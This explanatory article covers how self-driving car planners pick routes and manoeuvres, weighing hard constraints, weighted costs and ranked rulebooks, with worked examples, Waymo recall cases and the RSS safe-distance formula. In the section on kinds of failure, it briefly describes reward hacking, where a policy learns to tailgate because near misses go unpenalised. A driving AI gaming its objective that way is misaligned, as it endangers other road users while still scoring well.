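# Safety Rules and Learned Objectives in Route and Manoeuvre Planning for Autonomous Vehicles

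## How does a self-driving car choose a route and a manoeuvre?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a road vehicle that software can drive without a person at the wheel. The software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to work out what is nearby. A part of the software called the planner decides where the vehicle goes and how it moves, and the software then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The planner has to obey traffic law and stay clear of other people while getting a passenger across town in reasonable time and some comfort. Engineers write some of these requirements as rules and turn others into numbers for the software to raise or lower. Training on recorded or simulated driving also shapes some of the planner's behaviour. The written and learned parts can conflict, and the car's behaviour then depends on how its builders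 combined them.

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has passed 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo does not publish its planner's code, but two open-source projects, Autoware and Apollo (from the Chinese technology company Baidu), publish theirs. Their code shows how a driverless car can plan such a trip.

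### The route

After a passenger enters a destination, Waymo's app shows the car's route to the passenger in green and the route to the destination in blue. According to Waymo, the car plans this route before the trip starts, using maps that already include traffic lights and other fixed features of the road. The pickup point is also planned, and Waymo says it may be a short walk away because of a closed road, building work or a parking ban at the kerb.

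A route is the sequence of roads to the destination. Planning software usually treats the road network as a graph, in which each stretch of road has a weight, such as its length, and searches for the route with the lowest total weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, one of the standard methods that *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists, works outwards from the start and always extends the partial route with the lowest total weight until it reaches the goal. A-star, another of these methods, adds an estimate of the distance still to go, so it explores fewer roads that lead the wrong way. The review treats route planning as a static problem, because the answer doesn't depend on what the car in the next lane is doing. According to the review, route planners should also save time and energy, not just find the shortest path.

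The result leaves a lot open. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, a route is a list of lane identifiers from the map, and it can contain several parallel lanes without choosing between them. The software computes it once, on request, and again only when something forces a change. A Waymo car may reroute because it missed a turn, because traffic kept it out of a turning lane, or to avoid a busy intersection. (The passenger still pays for the most direct route.)

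Every route also has to stay inside the operating domain, which is the roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is allowed to drive itself. The domain depends partly on official permission. A letter from Waymo to California's utilities commission describes an amended domain, dated November 2025, that includes San Diego and Sacramento. The company can also restrict the domain further. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

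### The manoeuvre and the trajectory

Once the car is moving, it has to choose a manoeuvre, a discrete action for the next several seconds. It can follow the vehicle ahead, yield, overtake, change lane, or nudge, which means shifting sideways a little to get past something. The trajectory is the exact path and speed over those seconds, which the steering and brakes then follow. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) finds the boundary between manoeuvre and trajectory somewhat blurred, and Baidu's planner shows why.

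Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, describe a system that plans a trajectory for each candidate lane before choosing a lane. It considers changing lanes when the route requires it or something is blocking the current lane. For each candidate lane, the planner applies the relevant traffic rules and computes the best trajectory it can find. It then compares these trajectories using a cost function and safety rules, and its choice of trajectory determines the manoeuvre.

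The comparison needs a cost function, a formula that gives each plan a number so that the planner can pick the lowest. Apollo's planner handles path and speed in turn, with a formula for each. The path cost is a sum of three terms:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{smooth}} + C_{\text{obs}} + C_{\text{guidance}}$$

The smoothness term grows with sharp or sudden changes of direction. The guidance term grows as the car strays from an ideal line, generally the middle of the lane. The obstacle term is zero while an obstacle is far enough away, rises as the gap shrinks, and jumps to a very large value once the car would come closer than a safety buffer. For speed, let $S(t)$ be the distance the car has travelled along its path by time $t$:

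$$C(S) = w_1\!\int\! g(S' - V_{\text{ref}})\,dt + w_2\!\int\! (S'')^2 dt + w_3\!\int\! (S''')^2 dt + w_4\, C_{\text{obs}}(S)$$

Here $S'$ is speed, $S''$ is acceleration, and $S'''$ is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. $V_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference speed that depends on the speed limit and the curve of the road, and $g$ applies different penalties to driving above and below it. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each concern counts. Raising $w_1$ makes the car hold its speed more firmly, while raising $w_4$ makes it give up speed to keep its distance from obstacles.

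A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must satisfy, however well the plan does in other respects. For example, a trajectory that exceeds the maximum speed is rejected even if it is smooth. Fan and colleagues treat traffic regulations as hard constraints and decisions to yield, overtake or nudge as negotiable. Their planner includes a target speed in the cost function and also sets a hard upper bound that the final speed profile may not exceed. They also note that a simple rule that halts a lane change whenever there is a vehicle behind is safe, but a car that follows it will struggle to change lanes in traffic.

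Path and speed affect each other, so the planner alternates between a path step and a speed step. In one worked example, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and an obstacle is coming towards it at the same speed. They would meet 40 metres ahead, so the path step plans to pass on the right at that point. The speed step then slows the car to 5 metres per second for the pass. The slower car would meet the obstacle earlier, at 30 metres, so the path step moves the pass there. The speed step then lets the car accelerate again at the 40-metre mark. Both steps start with a coarse search over a grid of options, which makes choices such as whether to pass on the left or right, and then smooth the result by optimisation.

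The car has to plan quickly. Fan and colleagues' trajectories cover at least eight seconds or 200 metres, and computing one took less than 100 milliseconds on average on 2018 hardware. Autoware's trajectories usually run for ten seconds, with a point every tenth of a second. In Apollo, a timer triggers the planner at a fixed frequency, so a new trajectory replaces the old one long before the car reaches its end. Fan and colleagues want decisions to stay consistent from one cycle to the next, because other drivers could not predict the movements of a car that changed its lane choice every cycle.

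### What the planner knows about other road users

The planner relies on estimates. Perception software turns sensor data into objects with positions and labels, and prediction software estimates a likely future path for each moving object. Suppose it predicts that a car in the next lane will move into the self-driving car's lane 40 metres ahead, two seconds from now. Apollo's speed step marks that range of time and distance as occupied and looks for a speed profile that avoids it. If the other driver stays in their lane, the self-driving car has slowed unnecessarily. If the prediction misses a real cut-in, the planner leaves no room for it.

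Rules also depend on perception. "Stop for a school bus with flashing lights" takes effect only when the software has labelled the object as a school bus and the lights as flashing. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, where a small perception error leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Kapse also notes that object detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label, dropping context the planner could have used. Some rules are designed to allow for what the sensors cannot see. For example, Autoware has one that makes the car wait before turning across a lane hidden by a large vehicle.

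### Modular and end-to-end planners

Apollo and Autoware's default planner are modular. Perception, prediction, planning and control are separate pieces of software with defined interfaces, so engineers can inspect what passes between them and often trace a fault to one module. However, errors accumulate from one module to the next, and each module has only part of the information. Autoware's developers explain that, within the planner, a module that picks the manoeuvre before another has calculated the motion has to choose conservatively. They say merging the two would improve the driving but make it hard to change the decisions alone, for instance to suit another region's traffic rules.

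An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or steering commands. Such a network is a policy, a trained mapping from perception to action. An early example, ALVINN (1989), took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32. It passed them through 29 hidden units and output how sharply to turn to head for the middle of the road.

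Engineers train a policy by having it copy recorded human driving, or by letting it learn from trial and error under a reward function, which gives the score the system is trained to maximise over time. The function might add points for getting closer to the destination and deduct them for a collision. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo uses such rewards and penalties in simulation. A reward function resembles a cost function with the sign reversed, but the two are used at different times. A planner like Apollo's evaluates its cost function on the road in every cycle, whereas a reward function shapes the policy during training, and the finished policy can drive without it.

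In a modular planner, an engineer can point to the place where the speed limit enters, but a pure end-to-end network has no such place. If the car keeps to the limit, it does so because training made that behaviour likely. In exchange, the network's perception and decisions can improve together, towards one goal. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, identify this as the main attraction, and the shortage of rare, dangerous events in the training data as a main obstacle.

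Many systems fall between modular and end-to-end designs. Xu and colleagues describe networks that keep perception, prediction and planning as internal stages but train them jointly. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems, while Waymo puts a separate checking layer behind its learned driver. Autoware users can also switch to a learned planner while the route search and final safety check keep running.

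### Three kinds of failure

A planner can optimise its objective correctly and still drive unsafely if the objective leaves out something important. For example, if a reward increases with speed and decreases only for collisions, a policy could learn to follow other cars too closely, because near misses don't reduce its reward. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking.

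A planner has a wrong priority when it puts the less important of two aims first in some situation, even though both aims are reasonable and its designers meant it to pursue both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an example, in which Waymo cars that were stopping for school buses drove on to avoid holding up the bus or another priority vehicle.

Even if the objective and the priorities are sound, the software cannot apply them to a hazard it does not recognise. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

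Someone on the pavement cannot tell these apart, because only the car's trajectory is visible. Cars have passed stopped school buses for different reasons, but a camera on the bus would have recorded much the same offence each time. Besides the priority fault, there was an incident in Atlanta in September 2025, when Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle (The Washington Times, 2025). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of another incident, in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

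The repairs have little in common. Better detection of stop arms would not have helped cars that had already stopped for the bus and then moved off for another reason. To find the cause, engineers need the car's internal records of how it labelled the objects around it, what it predicted they would do, and how it scored the plans it compared. Autoware outputs some of this information while driving, such as the position of the obstacle that caused a stop. An end-to-end network may have no explicit labels or rankings to look up. Even with good access to records, the cause may remain unclear. In May 2026, a month after the Phoenix events, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo told the regulator that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

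## Should a safety rule be a hard limit, a cost or a ranked priority?

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a self-driving car's lane, beside a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. The oncoming lane is empty, so the car can either wait or cross the line and pass. Passing takes 8 seconds. Each second of delay carries a penalty of 1, and crossing the line carries a penalty of 50. Whether the car waits depends on how long the van will stay and on the mathematical form of the rule about the line.

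Let $z$ be a candidate plan and $J(z)$ its ordinary cost, here just the delay. Each rule $i$ has a violation score $V_i(z)$, which is zero if the plan obeys the rule and grows as the plan breaks it more badly.

### Three forms of the same rule

A hard limit removes plans from consideration:

$$\min_{z} J(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(z)=0\ \text{ for every rule } i$$

Every plan that crosses the line is out, so the car waits. If the van has broken down, it waits indefinitely.

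A weighted cost keeps all the plans and charges for violations:

$$\min_{z} J(z)+\sum_i w_i V_i(z)$$

Crossing now has a cost of 8 + 50 = 58. If the planner predicts that the van will leave in 30 seconds, waiting has the lower cost, so the car waits. If it predicts 120 seconds, the car crosses. The weight sets how much extra delay the planner will accept to avoid a crossing, which here is 50 seconds.

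A ranking puts the rules in order, and a lower rule counts only among plans that do equally well on all the higher ones. Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic, because dictionaries work the same way: the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. The planner solves a series of problems:

$$V_1^*=\min_z V_1(z),\qquad V_2^*=\min_{z:\,V_1(z)=V_1^*} V_2(z),\qquad \ldots$$

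It then picks the plan with the lowest $J(z)$ from those that remain. If the line ranks above progress, the car waits as long as it would under a hard limit. If progress ranks above the line, the car crosses even when the van would have left in 9 seconds, because 8 seconds is less than 9. Most drivers would probably wait half a minute but not two minutes, and neither order produces that behaviour.

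In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) simulated a car approaching an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When both lane boundaries were hard limits, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue, creating a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When the boundaries were costs, the car could pass on the left where the road allowed passing, or use the shoulder where the oncoming lane was too dangerous.

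They still want a hard limit for collisions. With that limit, the car avoids any collision that some combination of steering and braking can prevent, however much comfort it has to sacrifice. Giving a collision a cost a million times that of a sharp turn is a poor substitute, because costs that differ by orders of magnitude can make the optimisation numerically unstable, and the car may then steer erratically.

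### An ambulance behind the car

Now an ambulance comes up behind the car. A raised kerb separates the two lanes up to where the car is waiting, so the ambulance can't get past until the car moves. Another rule forbids the car from holding up an emergency vehicle. If the car waits, it breaks that rule, and if it crosses, it breaks the rule about the line.

If both rules are hard limits, the optimiser cannot return a plan because none is permitted. With a ranking it still can, and the car crosses the line if the ambulance rule ranks above the line rule and stays where it is otherwise. Before the ambulance arrived, the car behaved the same whether the line rule was a hard limit or was ranked above progress.

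Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, built their ranking system for the self-driving company nuTonomy around cases like this. Their system has no concept of an infeasible problem. They write that when every possible outcome is terrible, the vehicle still "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

Engineers who prefer hard limits have a common repair, the slack variable. Write the limit as $g(z)\le 0$, where $g$ might be how far the car is over the line in metres. The softened version is

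$$\min_{z,\,s}\; J(z)+w\,s\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(z)\le s,\quad s\ge 0$$

The slack $s$ is the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit, and each unit of slack adds $w$ to the plan's cost. The planner can now always find a plan, but the limit has become a weighted cost. With the ambulance waiting, which rule the car breaks depends on the weights on the two slacks and on how far each plan would break each rule. Gerdes and Thornton accept this as a hybrid in which the car follows rules until they conflict and then compares costs.

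### When is a penalty large enough?

A big enough penalty can reproduce a hard limit exactly, but only if it has the right shape. Suppose that each metre over the line would improve the rest of the plan's cost by $\lambda$. With a linear penalty, going over by $s$ metres changes the total by $(w-\lambda)s$. Once $w$ is larger than $\lambda$, any overstep makes the total worse, so the best choice is $s=0$ and the line holds. With a squared penalty, the change is $ws^2-\lambda s$, which is lowest at

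$$s=\frac{\lambda}{2w}$$

This is never zero. Doubling the weight halves the overstep but doesn't remove it, because the first few millimetres are almost free.

The van is a harder case, because the car either crosses the line or it doesn't. To keep the car behind the line, the penalty has to exceed the expected wait minus 8 seconds. A one-hour blockage needs a penalty above 3,592, and no finite penalty is enough for every possible wait. In practice, engineers often settle for a penalty larger than any other term in the formula can reach. The collision-avoidance system in *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (2019) adds a large fixed penalty to any trajectory that brakes harder than 10 metres per second squared or turns too fast. These limits were not strictly hard constraints, but the optimiser never chose a trajectory that broke them.

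*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype planner from the truck-automation company Torc Robotics. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights of the tiers differ by orders of magnitude. Only the physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard limits, and even the collision-avoidance rule can be broken at a penalty. The team chose squared penalties, which are smoother than linear ones and made the solver much more reliable over 28,131 runs. They knew the drawback when they made this choice, and compliance with the safety rules settled just below 100%.

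Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Across sixteen safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of a replay of the human driver. But compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.9 for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces, mainly in scenes where the planner had strayed furthest from the human's path. They say that their weights only bias the planner towards the higher tiers, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a breach of a safety rule.

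### The case for weights, and the trades they permit

The best argument for treating traffic law as a cost is that human drivers already weigh it against speed and traffic flow. Gerdes and Thornton give the examples of rolling stops at junctions, motorway traffic a little above the limit, and city drivers who cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle. A self-driving car that treated every traffic law as absolute would slow everyone else down, and Gerdes and Thornton doubt that the public would accept it. They therefore propose firm rules for avoiding collisions and costs for breaking traffic law.

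A constraint resembles deontology, the view in moral philosophy that some duties bind whatever the consequences, while a cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) applies this pairing to vehicle control, where both ethical and legal duties have to become either constraints or costs. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with several choices of rule and cost, using an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. Thornton also used virtue ethics, which is based on what a good agent in a given role would do, to help weight path following, obstacle avoidance and obedience to the law against each other.

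Thornton described three options to New Atlas. If the line is a strict constraint, the car has to stop completely. Otherwise, it could cross the line as little as possible and squeeze past the obstacle, which would be "very uncomfortable" for the passenger on that side, or it could move well into the other lane and leave plenty of room. *Ethics of automated vehicles* argues more broadly for goal functions that let a car break a traffic rule when this reduces risk, such as by speeding or mounting the pavement.

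The main objection to weights is that they permit trades nobody approved. In the ambulance example, suppose an engineer adds a cost of 5 for each second that the car delays the ambulance. If the van will leave in $W$ seconds, waiting costs $W+5W=6W$. Crossing the line costs 98: 8 for the car's own delay, 50 for the line and 40 for the 8 seconds the ambulance loses while the car gets past the van. The car will therefore hold up the ambulance for as long as 16 seconds to avoid crossing into an empty lane. Nobody decided that 16 seconds was acceptable; it follows from three weights that different engineers may have set for different reasons.

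Gerdes and Thornton also cite an example from the engineer Noah Goodall. A car that minimises expected injury might hit a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. Each step of the calculation is sensible, but it puts riders at greater risk of being hit because they wear helmets.

Weights are also hard to set. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue that good weights vary a lot from one scenario to another and often require engineers to rescale quantities as different as metres and seconds. A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. If three plans have scores for line violation and delay of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), a planner that minimises the weighted sum will never choose the middle plan, whatever the two weights are.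 The middle plan's total is six times the sum of the weights, while at least one extreme plan's total is at most five times that sum.

### How traffic law becomes a number

Weights and rankings both need a score for how badly a plan breaks a rule, and traffic law doesn't provide one. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules fuzzy and poorly defined. They rewrote the legal rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and evaluated the results on a public dataset.

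In this language, the operator $\mathbf{G}$ means that something holds at every moment, $\mathbf{F}$ that it holds at some moment, and $\mathbf{U}$ that one thing holds until another does. "Stay stopped until the light is green" becomes $\text{stopped}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{green}$. The rule about the solid line becomes $\mathbf{G}(\neg\,\text{over line})$, which means that at every moment the car is not over the line.

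Real traffic law usually has exceptions. A reader's comment beneath New Atlas's article quotes a road rule that lets a driver cross a continuous line to avoid an obstruction, if the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic, crossing is "necessary and reasonable", and the driver can do it safely. A rough translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{over line}\rightarrow \text{obstruction}\wedge\text{clear view}\wedge\text{reasonable}\wedge\text{safe}\big)$$

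Under this version, passing the van might not break any rule, in which case the conflict disappears. Some deadlocks occur because engineers encoded a prohibition but left out its exception. But someone still has to define "reasonable" for the software. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores each rule with layers of exceptions, so that a monitor can distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. Halder and colleagues doubt that engineers can list every combination in advance.

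Formal rules also let engineers look for conflicts before a car encounters them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) translates rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. It proposes running several automata in parallel to find rules that contradict each other.

Linear temporal logic normally gives only true or false. Signal temporal logic, the version that Halder and colleagues use, also gives a number called robustness, which is positive when a plan satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks the rule. The calculation starts from a margin at each moment, such as the distance between the car's side and the line. For "and", it takes the smaller of two margins. For $\mathbf{G}$ it takes the smallest margin over time, and for $\mathbf{F}$ the largest. If $\eta$ is the robustness of a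 rule for plan $z$, the violation is

$$V(z)=-\min(0,\eta(z))$$

Suppose the car's margins from the line at five successive moments are 0.4, 0.1, −0.9, −0.9 and 0.3 metres. The smallest is −0.9, so the violation is 0.9. This score ignores duration, so a car that spends half a minute 0.9 metres over the line gets the same score as one that spends two seconds there. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that combines distance with duration. It needs a weight to set how much each counts, so even a strict ranking of rules can involve a trade-off between distance and duration within a single rule.

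### Rulebooks

A rule in Censi and colleagues' system is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. They advise engineers to think carefully about what the car should do when it has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule that scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise gives a car that is already speeding no reason to slow down, whereas multiplying the excess speed by the time spent above the limit gives it one. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid an impact still brakes as hard as it can.

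A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order, meaning that some pairs of rules have a priority between them and others do not. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule that ranks higher:

$$r(x)>r(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{there is a rule } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

If the rulebook ranks every rule against every other, it orders outcomes lexicographically. Otherwise, some outcomes are not comparable, and the manufacturer may choose between them.

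Censi and colleagues give an example similar to the blocked lane. The top rule is to avoid getting stuck behind the obstacle. Below it are staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, with no order between them, and the lowest rule is to keep the path short. A car that squeezes past inside its lane breaks the clearance rule, while one that swings out breaks the lane rule. The rulebook ranks neither manoeuvre above the other, but it ranks both above stopping. When they ran the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, ranking the lane rule above the clearance rule kept the car in its lane, and the reverse order sent it across the boundary.

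This rulebook improves on a simple ranking of lane-keeping against progress because it splits progress into two rules. Avoiding getting stuck ranks above staying in the lane, while saving a few seconds ranks below it. The car will therefore cross the line to pass a broken-down van, but not just to save time. However, part of the difficulty has moved from ranking the rules to defining them, since the planner now has to decide whether a van with its hazard lights on and a driver inside counts as a blockage.

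Another test shows that ranking rules by priority can lead to a faster impact. The planner was given false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too fast to stop in time. When a single rule covered all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. The car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. They note that this ranking captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model best known for its safe-distance formulas.

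Later planners restrict the ranking to a strict order that a computer can search quickly. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks avoiding collisions above not crossing solid lines, which it ranks above not crossing dashed lines. Its test scenes include a stationary vehicle that the car detects too late to stop for, and a double-parked vehicle that the car can pass without leaving its lane.

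### When a tiny gain decides

Halder and colleagues work on minimum-violation planning, which looks for the plan that breaks the rules least when no plan can obey them all. They give an example of how a ranking can go wrong. One plan has violation scores of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one, while another has 3.006 and 2. A planner that follows the ranking picks the first plan because 3.005 is smaller, and ignores the 98-point difference on the lower rule. If the higher rule were measured in metres, the choice would depend on a single millimetre. The ambulance example has the same flaw, because with the ambulance rule on top, the car crosses the line even to save the ambulance one second.

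Their remedy is to sort violations into a few levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much higher one. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules rank avoiding a collision first, then making progress, then keeping to the lane. Each plan's score lists its violation levels in that order. A plan that overtakes and returns to its lane scores (0, 1, 1), one that keeps to its lane and makes little progress scores (0, 5, 0), and one that collides scores (1, 4, 0).

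Levels also make the computation easier, because a planner can combine them into a single number. If each level is read as one digit of a three-digit number, these scores become 11, 50 and 140, and the plan with the smallest number is best. This is in effect a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1, and a lower-ranked rule can never outweigh a higher-ranked one, because no level is higher than 9. Halder and colleagues do the same with binary digits, so an ordinary single-objective solver can handle the whole ranking.

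Levels also solve the problem of the van. The planner can rank progress above not crossing the line, and treat all delays of under a minute as equal. If the van will leave in 30 seconds, waiting and crossing tie on progress, so the car follows the line rule and waits. If the van will leave in 120 seconds, crossing is better for progress, so the car crosses. An engineer or regulator can read and dispute a one-minute threshold more easily than a penalty of 50. But levels can also put two plans in the wrong order. When both plans fall into the same level on an important rule, a less important rule determines the choice, even if one plan was clearly better on the important one.

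### Can ordinary weights reproduce a ranking?

Without levels, a strict ranking is slow because a planner with $L$ tiers has to solve $L+1$ optimisation problems in every cycle, and there are ten or more cycles a second. Many engineers therefore solve a single weighted problem with the weights set far apart, such as 100, 10 and 1, hoping to get the same answer.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when this succeeds. Their theory covers convex problems, in which a blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. If $z^*$ is the plan that the ranking selects, a set of weights reproduces it exactly when

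$$J(z)+\sum_i w_iV_i(z)\;\ge\;J(z^*)+\sum_i w_iV_i(z^*)\quad\text{for every plan } z$$

With linear penalties and suitably simple constraints, the weights that pass this test form a region with flat sides, and a quick calculation can find a point well inside it. With squared penalties, no finite weights are exact if relaxing a rule at its limit would bring any benefit, as in the earlier calculation with $\lambda$.

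The weights calibrated on recorded driving differed greatly from 100, 10 and 1, and in nine of eleven scenario classes they were nearly equal. Where the ranking did restrict the choice, the comfort tier needed a weight of at least about 89, but the usual recipe gave it 10. Spacing the tiers far apart had made the lowest tier's weight too small relative to the ordinary cost of the plan.

In simulated driving, no single set of weights matched the ranking throughout an episode, and a set that matched at one planning step typically no longer matched at the next. This is strong evidence against treating a fixed set of weights as a ranking, although it comes from one research group's simulations. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest using weights most of the time, checking the result, and running the full ranking if it fails the check. However, their check caught only some of the failures.

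### Mixing the forms

The practical designs combine the three forms. Hard limits make most sense for what the vehicle physically can't do, such as stop faster than its brakes allow, because that doesn't change in an emergency. Rules that people may have to break need an order of priority, or at least a penalty for breaking them. Weights suit aims that nobody would put in a strict order, and rulebooks allow them for this purpose. For one manoeuvre near a junction, Censi and colleagues gave equal rank to a rule discouraging lane changes too close to the junction and a rule discouraging sharp turns, and combined them in a weighted sum.

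Halder and colleagues would use a ranking only after other methods have failed. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If its trajectory breaks a rule, a repair step may try to fix it. If both fail, the minimum-violation planner chooses which rule to break. Because this planner breaks a rule on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

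Someone also has to choose the order of the rules, and an order that looks sensible can fail in traffic, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other groups open to debate. They wanted the priorities for safety and liability to be set by national and global regulations after public discussion, not by engineers.

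## What does a formal safe-distance rule guarantee?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which specifies how much distance a car must keep from others and what it must do when that distance gets too short. They proved that a car following RSS never causes a crash, as long as other road users stay within assumed limits. They wanted regulators to set a few numbers, whereas Censi and colleagues, two years later, wanted regulators to rank a car's rules.

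"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because, it argues, test driving could never supply enough evidence. It estimates that an hour of human driving carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that, and the paper argues that any change to the planning software restarts the count. It also argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator may predict one version of the software well and still miss some odd behaviour in the next version that confuses human drivers. The rarity of crashes also makes them a noisy signal for training a policy.

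### The safe distance

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides can't stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which comes from the duty of care in tort law: to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
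2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way when someone is already in the way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, they consider the worst case that a following driver should be ready for. The front car brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes too. The smallest safe gap is

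$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time, then brakes by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

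Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car's minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 43.2 metres. Changing one number at a time gives very different gaps:

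| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 m |
| Response time is 0.8 s | 54.7 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the required gap, and the proof is valid for both values. But the guarantee for the shorter gap holds only if the car can brake at the higher rate. If a car keeps that gap, 23.9 metres, but a wet road or worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s², the worst case ends in an impact at 12.4 metres per second, about 45 km/h.

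### Why a car that follows the rule doesn't cause a crash

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting, plus a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

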